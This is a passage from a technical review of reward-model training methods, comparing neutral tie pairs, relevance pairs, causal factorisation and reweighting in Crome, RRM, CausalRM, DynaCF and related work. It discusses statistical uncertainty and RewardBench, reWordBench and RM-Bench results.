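where n = 456 and b − c is about 35. The paper does not give b and c separately, but their sum can be bounded roughly. If the two models made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 197 prompts, and the standard error would be 3.1 points. Models with the same base and much of the same training data should disagree less often. With 100 disagreements, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The observed gain of 7.7 points is about 2.5 standard errors even on the pessimistic assumption of unrelated mistakes.

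Variation between training runs is harder to assess. Srivastava and colleagues trained the ordinary model, RRM and the full IQN version three times each, but they report no repeated runs for the quality-only, PARA, CAN or mixed versions. Even the IQN result in the ablation appears to come from one run, because its leads over RRM (0.7 points on Chat-Hard and 5.4 on average) match a single run listed elsewhere in the paper. The means of the three runs give leads of 1.25 and 5.30.

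The IQN score is fairly consistent across repeated runs, averaging 87.84% on RewardBench (standard deviation 0.09 points) and 72.30% on Chat-Hard (standard deviation 0.39 points). The main uncertainty is the quality-only model's score on Chat-Hard, about 65.0%, because only one is reported. If IQN had no real advantage, that score would have to be about 7 points below the quality-only model's true average. This is unlikely, because the three pairwise models with repeated runs all have standard deviations below 0.9 points on Chat-Hard.

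However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.57 at the 95% level. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The 1.9-point IQN gain on RewardBench would still stand out, but the deficits of 0.1 and 0.2 points for CAN and PARA would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. These two versions therefore show no improvement on RewardBench, but the deficits are not good evidence that they are worse.

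The 1.1-point IQN deficit on reWordBench is also too small to rely on. The paper gives four different figures for the lead of the IQN version over RRM on this benchmark:

| Where the figure appears | Lead over RRM on reWordBench |
|---|---|
| Summary of the appendix results | 7.0 |
| Comparison with accuracy on UltraFeedback | 8.0 |
| Neutral-pair ablation | 8.1 |
| Main reWordBench chart | 9.1 |

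Some of this spread is probably variation between runs. RRM's score appears as 63.92% in one place and 64.68% in another. If 63.92% is one of three runs that average 64.68%, the standard deviation is at least 0.66 points. With a standard deviation of 0.66 for each model, the difference between single runs of two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so a 1.1-point deficit would not be unusual. The 3.3-point CAN gain would be about 3.5 standard deviations, so it is much better supported, though it also comes from one reported run per arm.

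The reWordBench average has a further problem. Srivastava and colleagues take a plain mean over the 23 edits, so an edit that applies to few items counts as much as one that applies to many. Wu and colleagues average over items instead, which gives the rarer edits less weight. In Srivastava and colleagues' main chart, three jailbreak prompts (instructions meant to make a model drop its safety rules) and the swap of answer formats in mathematics account for 6.7 points of the IQN version's 9.1-point lead over RRM. At the other extreme, the IQN version's accuracy is 31 points below RRM's when the losing Python code follows the winning code.

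A change of about 25 points on one edit can shift this average by 1.1 points. If the edit applies only to the 164 Python items in RewardBench, 25 points is about 41 items. The published ablation doesn't break results down by edit, so the IQN deficit could be a small general weakness or a large failure on one kind of code question. The CAN gain could also be concentrated in a few edits, although a single edit would have to improve by about 76 points to produce all of it.

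### The arms may have had different amounts of data

Training set size is a more serious concern than chance. Srivastava and colleagues do not report how many pairs each arm received, or whether they replaced the neutral pairs missing from the quality-only arm. If they did not, the quality-only model trained on less data and received fewer updates.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that this could matter. When they trained the full IQN version on less data, its RewardBench average fell by about as much as it does when the neutral pairs are missing:

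| Model | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full IQN version, about 230,000 pairs | 87.93 | 73.07 |
| Full IQN version, 80% of that number | 85.81 | 73.51 |
| Full IQN version, 67% of that number | 85.95 | 73.66 |
| Quality-changing pairs only, number unknown | about 86.0 | 1.1 above the IQN version in the ablation |

On reWordBench, too, accuracy rises slightly both when the training data shrink and when the neutral pairs are removed. If half of Crome's 150,000 synthetic pairs were neutral, removing them would leave 135,000 of 210,000 pairs, or 64%, which is close to the smallest set in the data-size experiment. The whole RewardBench gain from IQN could then come from having more training data.

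There are reasons to doubt this explanation. If size alone mattered, accuracy should have fallen further when the data shrank from 80% to 67%, but it did not. The CAN version also received additional pairs, but its Chat-Hard score rose by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.7 for IQN. If the two versions had similar amounts of data, the 6-point difference must come from the content of the pairs. The mixed version also supports this, since it kept 5.9 of the 7.7 points even though only half of its neutral pairs were IQN.

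That argument depends on how many neutral pairs of each type survived Crome's filter, which is also unreported. The filter drops ties that the baseline model already judges to be nearly even. Paraphrases that keep the original's style will often meet that criterion, so the PARA version may have trained on very few neutral pairs. This would explain why its results are so close to those of the quality-only model. The largest difference in any RewardBench category is 0.6 points, or about three Chat-Hard prompts. The PARA result is therefore weak evidence that paraphrases do not help.

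IQN pairs probably improve Chat-Hard accuracy in this setting, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Category scores for the models trained on less data would help settle this. If their Chat-Hard accuracy stayed near 72%, having less training data could not explain the quality-only model's 65%. A cleaner test would add quality-changing pairs to the quality-only arm so that every arm had the same total number of pairs.

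### Comparisons missing from the ablation

Every arm Srivastava and colleagues report includes both upgraded and degraded answers, so it is unknown whether the large gains on Safety and Reasoning come mainly from seeing poor answers improved or good answers damaged. Damaging an answer may be easier than improving it, since a language model can insert an error into a correct solution even if it can't repair an incorrect one. If degraded answers were enough, a developer could generate half as many rewrites and use a weaker model to write them.

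A model trained only on upgrades could also learn to favour Gemini's wording, in which case neutral pairs that include the rewrites might help more than they do in the published ablation. Without one-directional arms, we can't tell how much of this bias is removed by training on both directions and how much is left for neutral pairs to correct.

The ablation also covers only one base model and one way of scoring answers. In the Bradley-Terry version built on the same Gemma model, full Crome scores 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard, despite training on IQN pairs. It beats the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by 7 points there, but this version has no quality-only arm to show which kind of pair is responsible. The gain from IQN in the pairwise model may therefore not carry over to the Bradley-Terry version.

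The paper also tests style more directly, but not on the ablated models. On 1,105 RewardBench items where the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one, full Crome is right 83.1% of the time, compared with 68.6% for RRM and 65.3% for the ordinary model. Neutral pairs ought to help on this kind of test, but a model trained only on quality-changing pairs might do just as well, since learning to recognise correct content also helps a reward model reject a long wrong answer.

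Srivastava and colleagues also report no policy trained or selected with the quality-only reward model. Their policy experiments compare full Crome with RRM and other baselines, so they don't show how much each kind of pair contributes to the gains. A reward model that scores 1.9 points higher on RewardBench might produce a noticeably better policy if the improvement removes a weakness the policy would otherwise exploit, or no better policy if the improvement is on prompts the policy is rarely given.

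## Has anyone tested neutral pairs alone, and what can stand in for that test?

Crome's ablation has no model trained only on neutral pairs. The nearest substitute is RRM, by Liu and colleagues. Like Crome, RRM trains on ties between off-topic answers, but it also includes pairs that teach the model to prefer relevant answers to irrelevant ones. If RRM stands in for the missing model, the interaction between neutral and quality-changing pairs is about +0.5 points on RewardBench, too small to distinguish from zero, and between −4 and −6 points on reWordBench. Both estimates depend on how much of RRM's benefit comes from its ties.

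### The missing arm

Crome does not test neutral pairs without quality-changing pairs. All five reward models in its neutral-pair ablation trained on quality-changing pairs, and its other experiments vary the base model, the preference data, the amount of data and the language model that writes the attribute lists.

Srivastava and colleagues replaced Crome's quality attributes with a fixed list of style attributes (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice), and accuracy on RewardBench fell well below that of full Crome. This is not a test of neutral pairs alone. They do not specify how they labelled the pairs, but if they followed Crome's usual rule, a rewrite with more emoji would be labelled better than the original, which would teach the reward model to value style instead of ignoring it.

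Varying λ, the weight on the tie loss, can't replace a test of neutral pairs alone either. Setting λ to zero gives the quality-only arm, and raising it gives the ties more weight, but the quality-changing pairs stay in the training data at every value.

A neutral-only arm would be cheap to run. IQN ties between original answers require no rewriting, and Srivastava and colleagues put the cost of training RRM, which uses a similar amount of data, at about $300. The experimenter would have to decide whether to include Gemini's rewrites in the ties, as Crome does. Including them keeps the neutral pairs identical to those in the combined arm, as the interaction formula requires, but leaving them out would better represent a developer who never paid for rewrites.

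### How RRM borrows answers from other prompts

In RRM's causal graph, S is the signal that depends on the prompt and A is the artifact. Leaving out a constant and a noise term, Liu and colleagues use this formula to show how a reward model can confuse the two:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(β_S × S + β_A × A)

A good reward model should have β_A = 0. But if A always equals S in the training data, only the sum β_S + β_A affects the fit. A model with β_S = 2 and β_A = 0 makes the same predictions on that data as one with β_S = 1 and β_A = 1, although the second rewards style.

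Moving answers between prompts breaks this link. Putting the same two answers under a different prompt changes S but not A. A can also vary without affecting which answer wins, if a relevant answer always beats an irrelevant one regardless of what the irrelevant one looks like.

In practice, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt borrows the answers to two other prompts. Each prompt then has six answers, which form 15 pairs. Three rules set the labels:

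- If both answers were written for the prompt, the original preference stands.
- If only one was, that answer wins.
- If neither was, the two tie.

Suppose the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", with "Dolphin and shark" preferred to "Dolphin and camel". It borrows "Canberra" and "Sydney, of course!" from a question about the capital of Australia, and "Eight minutes" and "An hour" from a question about boiling an egg. These invented examples cover every case:

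| Pair under the ocean prompt | Written for this prompt | Label | Pairs of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dolphin and shark" and "Dolphin and camel" | Both | Shark answer preferred | 1 |
| "Dolphin and shark" and "Canberra" | First only | Shark answer preferred | 4 |
| "Dolphin and camel" and "Canberra" | First only | Camel answer preferred | 4 |
| "Canberra" and "Sydney, of course!" | Neither | Tie | 2 |
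| "Canberra" and "Eight minutes" | Neither | Tie | 4 |

The first pair is the original, so the method adds 14 new ones. Liu and colleagues call eight of these "non-contextuals" and the other six "neutrals". The non-contextuals teach relevance, which is a coarse form of content. The camel answer is wrong, but it ranks above "Canberra" because it is on topic. Unlike Crome's quality-changing pairs, none of the eight compares a correct answer with an incorrect one on the same topic.

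The neutrals closely resemble IQN pairs, but only two of the six have exactly the same form (for example, "Canberra" paired with "Sydney, of course!"). The other four combine answers to two different prompts. The reward model has usually not seen such a pair under a prompt where one answer was better, so these ties give it less direct evidence that the prompt should change the verdict.

### The relevance pairs also discourage style

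RRM's two parts overlap, because the part that teaches content also teaches the model to ignore length. Under its own prompt, each answer beats four borrowed answers. It is also borrowed for two other prompts, and under each of them it loses to both of that prompt's own answers. Every answer therefore wins four of these comparisons and loses four. A model that only counted words would get about half of them right, so training would push it away from word counts even if the data contained no ties.

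This may explain the one ablation of RRM's parts that Liu and colleagues report. They trained a reward model without the neutrals and used it to train a policy, which had a win rate of 51.7% on one length-adjusted benchmark, compared with 52.5% for the full method. They give no RewardBench score for this reward model. The ablation also removes the ties and keeps the relevance pairs, so the RRM experiments lack a neutral-only arm too.

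The balance between wins and losses is exact only before filtering. Liu and colleagues generated 9.8 million new preference pairs from about 700,000 original ones, then put a random half of the new pairs through a filter like Crome's. The final training set has 2.4 million pairs, including the originals, so about 35% of the filtered pairs survived. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final set the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter probably caused this, because a model that favors long answers makes its worst mistakes when the irrelevant answer is longer. RRM's data therefore slightly favor shorter answers, whereas a set made only of ties would favor neither shorter nor longer ones.

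Liu and colleagues also state a proposition that training on the augmented data removes any causal arrow from the artifact to the preference. But the proposition still allows a length bonus that applies only to relevant answers, because that bonus depends on the prompt and so belongs to S, not A, under the paper's definitions. Off-topic ties don't penalise this bonus, and it fits every relevance pair.

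### RRM's gains are concentrated in Chat-Hard

Liu and colleagues raised the average RewardBench score of a pairwise reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-IT from 80.61% to 84.15%. Essentially all of the gain came from Chat-Hard, which rose by 14.0 points and so added 3.5 points to the four-category average. The changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Weighting every prompt equally, instead of every category, reduces the improvement to 1.4 points, or about 42 of the 2,985 prompts.

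Srivastava and colleagues retrained RRM in several settings to compare it with Crome. Their results and those in the original RRM paper give nine comparisons between RRM and an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Source and setting | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 9B, pairwise | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
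| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2B, pairwise | +0.7 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 9B, pairwise | −0.8 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | −0.1 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen 7B, pairwise | 0.0 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Qwen 7B, Bradley-Terry | +0.8 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 2B, pairwise | +1.3 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
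| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | +0.7 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Skywork preference data | +1.1 | +6.9 | +1.5 | +3.4 |

Chat-Hard improves by at least 6.5 points in all nine, while each of the other categories falls in at least one. (The 32.6-point gain in Reasoning is unusual because the ordinary model in that row scored 46.7%, below chance.) In Crome's own ablation, too, the models trained on answers moved to the wrong prompt did best on Chat-Hard. The Chat-Hard gain is by far the most consistent effect in this set of experiments, appearing with two families of base model, three preference datasets and both ways of scoring answers.

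It is less clear which part of RRM produces its gain. RRM's relevance pairs directly train the model to reject replies to the wrong prompt, and about half of Chat-Hard tests a harder form of this skill. Crome has no such pairs, yet adding IQN ties to its quality-changing pairs raised its Chat-Hard score by 7.7 points, about as much as RRM adds to ordinary preferences in the same setting. The ties therefore seem able to produce a gain of this size without relevance pairs. A neutral-only arm would show whether they could also do so without quality-changing pairs.

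### Why Crome's rerun of RRM scores lower

RRM averages 82.54% in the Crome paper, 1.6 points below the score Liu and colleagues published for the same base model. The two scores are not comparable because the training data differed. Liu and colleagues drew their 700,000 pairs from eight sources, including about 162,000 from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, and 27,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. For the Crome paper, Srivastava and colleagues used about 60,000 pairs, all from UltraFeedback. Their augmented set for RRM had about 230,000 pairs, a tenth the size of Liu and colleagues' augmented set.

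| Pairwise model, Gemma 9B | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, Liu and colleagues | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| Ordinary model, Srivastava and colleagues | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| RRM, Srivastava and colleagues | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |

The rerun scores 5.5 points higher than the original on Chat-Hard and 9.2 points lower on Safety. A poor reimplementation would probably not beat the original on Chat-Hard, the category where RRM helps most. The larger mixture also did not produce a better ordinary model, since that model scored higher on Reasoning but much lower on Chat-Hard. The rerun is the right comparison for Crome because both used the same preferences. Comparing Crome with the published 84.15% would mix the effect of the method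 with the effect of the data.

### An estimate of the interaction

RRM can stand in for the missing neutral-only arm of the four-arm test. The scores below all come from Srivastava and colleagues and are for pairwise models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The combined arm is Crome with IQN pairs.

| Benchmark | Original data | RRM in place of neutral only | Quality only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
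| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.5 | +1.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 72.3 | −0.2 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 87.1 | +2.6 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 | −1.4 |
| RewardBench average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 87.8 | +0.5 |
| reWordBench average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 72.8 | −5.8 |

The +0.5 on RewardBench is within the range of chance. Three of the four scores are means of three runs, but the quality-only score comes from one. If its standard deviation between runs lies between 0.1 and 0.56 points, roughly the range of the other three models, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.35 to 0.65. The choice of runs matters as well. Using single-run scores throughout, with 80.61% for the ordinary model, gives an interaction of almost exactly zero. (That 80.61% matches the ordinary model of Liu and colleagues only by coincidence, because the category scores differ.)

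On Chat-Hard, the gains are additive. RRM scores 7.4 points higher than the model trained on the original data, and adding IQN pairs improves the quality-only model by about as much. Quality-changing pairs contribute little in this category, so their gains barely overlap with those from the off-topic pairs.

Safety has the largest positive interaction because RRM lowers accuracy there, while IQN pairs barely change the quality-only model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that their labels can tie a safe answer with an unsafe one. Quality-changing pairs may protect the model from this side effect, which would be a real interaction. But Liu and colleagues also warn that their relevance rule can make an unsafe answer the winner, as when instructions for a crime beat a harmless recipe because the instructions fit the prompt. These relevance pairs, which Crome does not use, may have lowered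 RRM's accuracy on their own. In that case the +2.6 would come from using RRM in place of the missing arm and would not be evidence about neutral pairs.

The reWordBench result is clearly negative. The estimate ranges from −4.0 to −5.9, depending on which of the paper's slightly different scores for the same models are used. RRM gains 4.7 points over the original data, yet IQN pairs add nothing once the model has quality-changing pairs. A ceiling on accuracy cannot explain this. If off-topic pairs multiplied the odds of a correct choice by the same factor with or without quality-changing pairs, the combined model would score about 77.6%, but it scores about 73%. The simplest reading is that the two kinds of pairs fix many of the same weaknesses, so a model trained on quality-changing pairs gains less from off-topic ones.

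### How far the estimate can be trusted

RRM gets its gains from ties and relevance pairs together. It uses all its synthetic data for off-topic answers, whereas Crome splits a similar total between two kinds of pair. A model trained only on neutral pairs could therefore score higher or lower than RRM. Each point by which RRM overstates that model's score makes the interaction estimate one point too low.

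We can also calculate, without using RRM, how low the missing neutral-only score would have to be for the interaction to be positive. On RewardBench, IQN pairs add about 1.8 points to the quality-only model. The interaction is positive if the same ties would add less than that to a model trained on the original data, leaving it below about 83.0%. This is quite plausible, since RRM reaches only 82.5% even with relevance pairs included. On reWordBench, IQN pairs lower the quality-only model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. For the interaction to be positive there, ties alone would have to lower the accuracy of a model trained on the original data from 60.0% to below 58.9%. The relevance pairs would then have to account for more than all of RRM's 4.7-point gain.

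That is possible but seems unlikely, since ties directly penalise a preference based on style. A negative interaction on reWordBench is therefore the better supported of the two results, at least for IQN. The interaction may not be negative for CAN pairs, which raised reWordBench accuracy by 3.3 points when added to quality-changing pairs. RRM cannot replace a test of CAN pairs alone, because it contains no ties between relevant answers.

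### Two methods that separate quality from style inside the model

Some newer methods try to separate quality from style in the reward model's internal representation. Lu and colleagues treat the representation of an answer as a sum, f(w) + g(z), where w is the intention behind the prompt and z is everything in the answer that does not depend on that intention. They then train the reward to follow w more closely. Like RRM's relevance pairs, this training makes the reward depend more on the prompt. Ablating it would therefore measure the value of attending to the prompt, rather than compare ties with quality-changing pairs.

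Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, come closer to a four-arm test. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into a quality channel of 128 numbers and a style channel of 512, and computes the reward from the quality channel alone. A penalty on each channel limits how much information it can carry. Yang and colleagues tested the method with both penalties, with each one alone, and with neither, which gives all four arms of a factorial design. They measured accuracy on mathematics and on dialogue. For the dialogue test, they added a stock opening phrase to training answers, mostly the preferred ones.

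| Test | Neither penalty | Quality channel only | Style channel only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same sources as training | 60.4 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 70.1 | −0.8 |
| Mathematics, other sources | 74.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.6 | −2.5 |
| Dialogue, same source as training | 46.0 | 63.9 | 70.1 | 70.6 | −17.4 |
| Dialogue, other sources | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 61.2 | −6.9 |

Yang and colleagues describe the penalties as complementary, and using both does beat using either alone in every row. But these results don't support the stronger claim that each penalty makes the other more effective, because all four interactions are negative. The two interactions for mathematics are nearly zero on the odds scale. The two for dialogue are large mainly because the model with neither penalty scored below chance, so either penalty alone could improve it substantially.

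These results cannot substitute for the test missing from the Crome experiments, because all four versions trained on the same preference pairs. The penalties limit how much each channel can store, but neither adds examples of what to ignore or what to notice. CausalRM also has a component whose purpose is closer to that of neutral pairs. It predicts preferences from the style channel, and training alters the channel to make those predictions fail. Removing this component lowered the score by 3.1 points on mathematics from the same sources and by 4.1 on other sources. Its natural counterpart is the ordinary preference loss, which cannot be removed for comparison because there would then be no reward model to test.

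## What happens when a reward model is trained only to ignore style?

Methods that act only on style usually make a reward model better at choosing a good plain answer over a bad polished one. Several also make it slightly worse at judging content, especially where style and quality are correlated. DynaCF, which gives less weight to training pairs where the preference seems to depend on style, is an exception because accuracy rose even when both answers had the same style. Harsher methods produced reward models that penalised long answers or lists that people preferred.

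None of these methods adds quality-changing pairs, or relevance pairs like those in RRM. But the reward models are all also trained on ordinary preference or rating data, so they can still learn about content.

### A benchmark that separates style from content

Several of the experiments use RM-Bench, a benchmark with prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Its developers started from detailed answers with Markdown formatting and had a language model rewrite each one in two plainer forms (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). The benchmark compares each of the three forms of the better answer with each form of the worse one, which gives nine comparisons in three groups.

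| Split | Style of the two answers | Effect of a bias towards long, formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The better answer is longer or more formatted | Raises accuracy |
| Normal | Both have the same form | None |
| Hard | The worse answer is longer or more formatted | Lowers accuracy |

A simple model shows how to read the results:

score gap = content gap + b × style gap

Reducing b lowers accuracy on Easy, raises it on Hard and leaves Normal unchanged. When accuracy falls on Easy, the model may therefore only have lost an unfair advantage, but a fall on Normal is more worrying because it suggests the model has become worse at judging content.

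### Giving less weight to pairs that style decides

A longer winning answer does no harm in training if the reward model would still prefer it after trimming. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a weight for each training pair. Fixed rules strip the style from the winning answer by removing headings and bullets, cutting repetition and replacing confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. The rules are stricter for mathematics and code, where the edited answer must keep every number.

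During training, the current model scores the edited answer against the same rejected answer. Let m be the preferred answer's original lead and m′ its lead after the edit. With one edit per pair, the weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − |m − m′| − flip penalty)

The flip penalty applies only if the edited answer scores below the rejected one. For example, if the lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.9, the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If it shrinks to 0.2, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. DynaCF never uses the edited answers as training examples, so it adds neither ties nor new preferences.

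Liu, Miao and colleagues tested DynaCF on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, using human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

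Accuracy on Easy held steady and Normal rose by 3.8 points in the smaller model. Weakening the style bias alone would have lowered accuracy on Easy and left Normal unchanged, so this model also became better at judging content. This is probably because DynaCF gives more weight to the original pairs in which the preferred answer has better content.

The smaller model's safety score rises from 80.5% to 88.7%, which accounts for about half of its overall improvement, while its mathematics score rises by 1.9 points and its code score by 0.8. The larger model's overall gain is half as big. On RewardBench, the smaller model improves from 83.2% to 85.5% and the larger one from 86.9% to 87.5%. Liu, Miao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. They also did not train a policy with either reward model.

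The comparison does avoid one problem with Crome's ablation, because both arms train on the same pairs. Uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain either. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below the ordinary model's 69.0%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which styles to favour, so its scores give little indication of which pairs will later bias it.

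Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried training directly on the edited answers, labelling each one as better than the rejected answer. This lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.1% to 72.6% at a small loss weight and to 71.8% at a larger one. These labels were preferences instead of ties, so the result is not evidence against neutral pairs. The score may have fallen because the rules sometimes removed useful material along with the style.

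Deleting suspect pairs altogether seems to do more harm. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on deliberately format-biased data preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Removing every format-biased example reduced the bias but substantially lowered the RewardBench score. Deleting a pair because its good answer uses bold type also removes information about what makes that answer good.

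### Adding a bias to the losing answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took preference pairs in which neither answer showed it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. They fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for list structure and jargon.

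For the test, GPT-4o wrote two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the majority. Miscalibration fell for vagueness, jargon and length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred the more structured answer in about 90% of pairs, which matched the human rate. They preferred the sycophantic answer less often than people did. Fine-tuning lowered both rates, moving the models further from the human judges. Overcorrection is likely with these training pairs because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so a model can reduce its loss by penalising lists as well as by ceasing to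 reward them.

The published figures also allow a rough calculation of which mistakes changed. Let a be the share of pairs on which only the model prefers the answer with more of the feature, and b the share on which only people do. Then

miscalibration = a + b

model's preference rate − human preference rate = a − b

The human rate stays fixed, so the changes in miscalibration and in the model's preference rate determine the changes in a and b. The last two columns below assume that both published rates cover the same pairs.

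| Feature | Model's preference for the feature | Miscalibration (95% interval) | Feature wrongly favoured (a) | Feature wrongly rejected (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −26 | +4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −21 | +4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −9 | +6 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | −3 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | −2 | +6 |

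For all five features, the models more often rejected an answer with the feature when people preferred that answer. This harm was small compared with the benefit for vagueness and jargon, about two-thirds as large as the benefit for length, and larger than the benefit for structure and sycophancy.

The evidence for overcorrection is only suggestive. The test used only about 100 pairs per feature, and the intervals for length, structure and sycophancy all include zero. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the results before and after fine-tuning as separate samples even though both come from the same test pairs. The sycophancy result also may not be a failure, since a developer may want less flattery than most judges prefer.

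Tie labels would not necessarily have solved the problem with lists. If people prefer the structured version in 90% of these pairs, a tie label is wrong for most of them, and training on ties would pull the model's preference towards 50%, further from the human rate. Before using tie labels, the developer has to decide whether structure is spurious for a given prompt.

Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same after each fine-tuning run. Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the average score by about 0.9%. A few hundred targeted pairs therefore seem to do little general damage, although RewardBench may not detect a new tendency to reject useful lists. *RewardExplainer* (2026) builds training pairs of the same form for biases that a separate model discovers, so it carries the same risk of overcorrection.

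### Giving an answer and its paraphrase the same score

The robust reward model from Wu and colleagues comes closer to training on neutral pairs. Human ratings supply a target score s for each answer y, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct writes a paraphrase y′. Training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term trains the model to score quality, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues set α to 10. If an answer is rated 3.0 and the model gives it 3.2 but gives its paraphrase 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so consistency strongly influences training. The ratings in the first term keep the model from giving every answer the same score.

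Robustness improved, as the earlier comparison of chat prompts showed, but accuracy on the original RewardBench items fell in every category.

| Category | Original items, ordinary training | Original items, paraphrases as extra data | Original items, consistency training | Edited items, ordinary training | Edited items, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
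| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Performance on the original items drops by an average of 3.7 points. About two-thirds of that drop also occurs when the paraphrases are added as training data with the same ratings but without the consistency penalty, so the penalty does not cause most of it. Some paraphrases may have left out a detail or introduced an error while keeping the original rating.

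In Safety, accuracy also fell on the edited items. The drop from original to edited items was smaller only because accuracy on the original items was lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

They argue that accuracy on edited items is the better guide to quality, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. Their policy results give this some support. They used best-of-64 selection and also fine-tuned a policy on the selected answers. An AI judge preferred the results from the consistent reward model in every setting, by up to 59% to 41% excluding ties. The judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, so a shared bias toward certain wording could have contributed. Still, the reward model selected better answers despite losing a few points of benchmark accuracy.

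### Does ignoring style dull judgement of content?

Other methods show the trade-off more directly because they change an existing reward model or reweight its data without adding pairs. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a reward model's internal activity into thousands of features and switches off ten that respond to Markdown formatting. It compares this with a cruder method that subtracts the average difference in activity between formatted and plain versions of the same answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests an earlier correction that estimates how rewards vary with length and subtracts the estimate from each score.

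Wang and colleagues use a different method, which they call patterning. They estimate how each of about 74,500 training pairs affects a reward model's loss on the RM-Bench splits. They then reweight the pairs to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrain it. For the 5% of pairs whose new weight is negative, they swap the preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
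|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| Switching off formatting features, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Subtracting the estimated length effect, FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Subtracting the average formatting difference, Skywork | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 |

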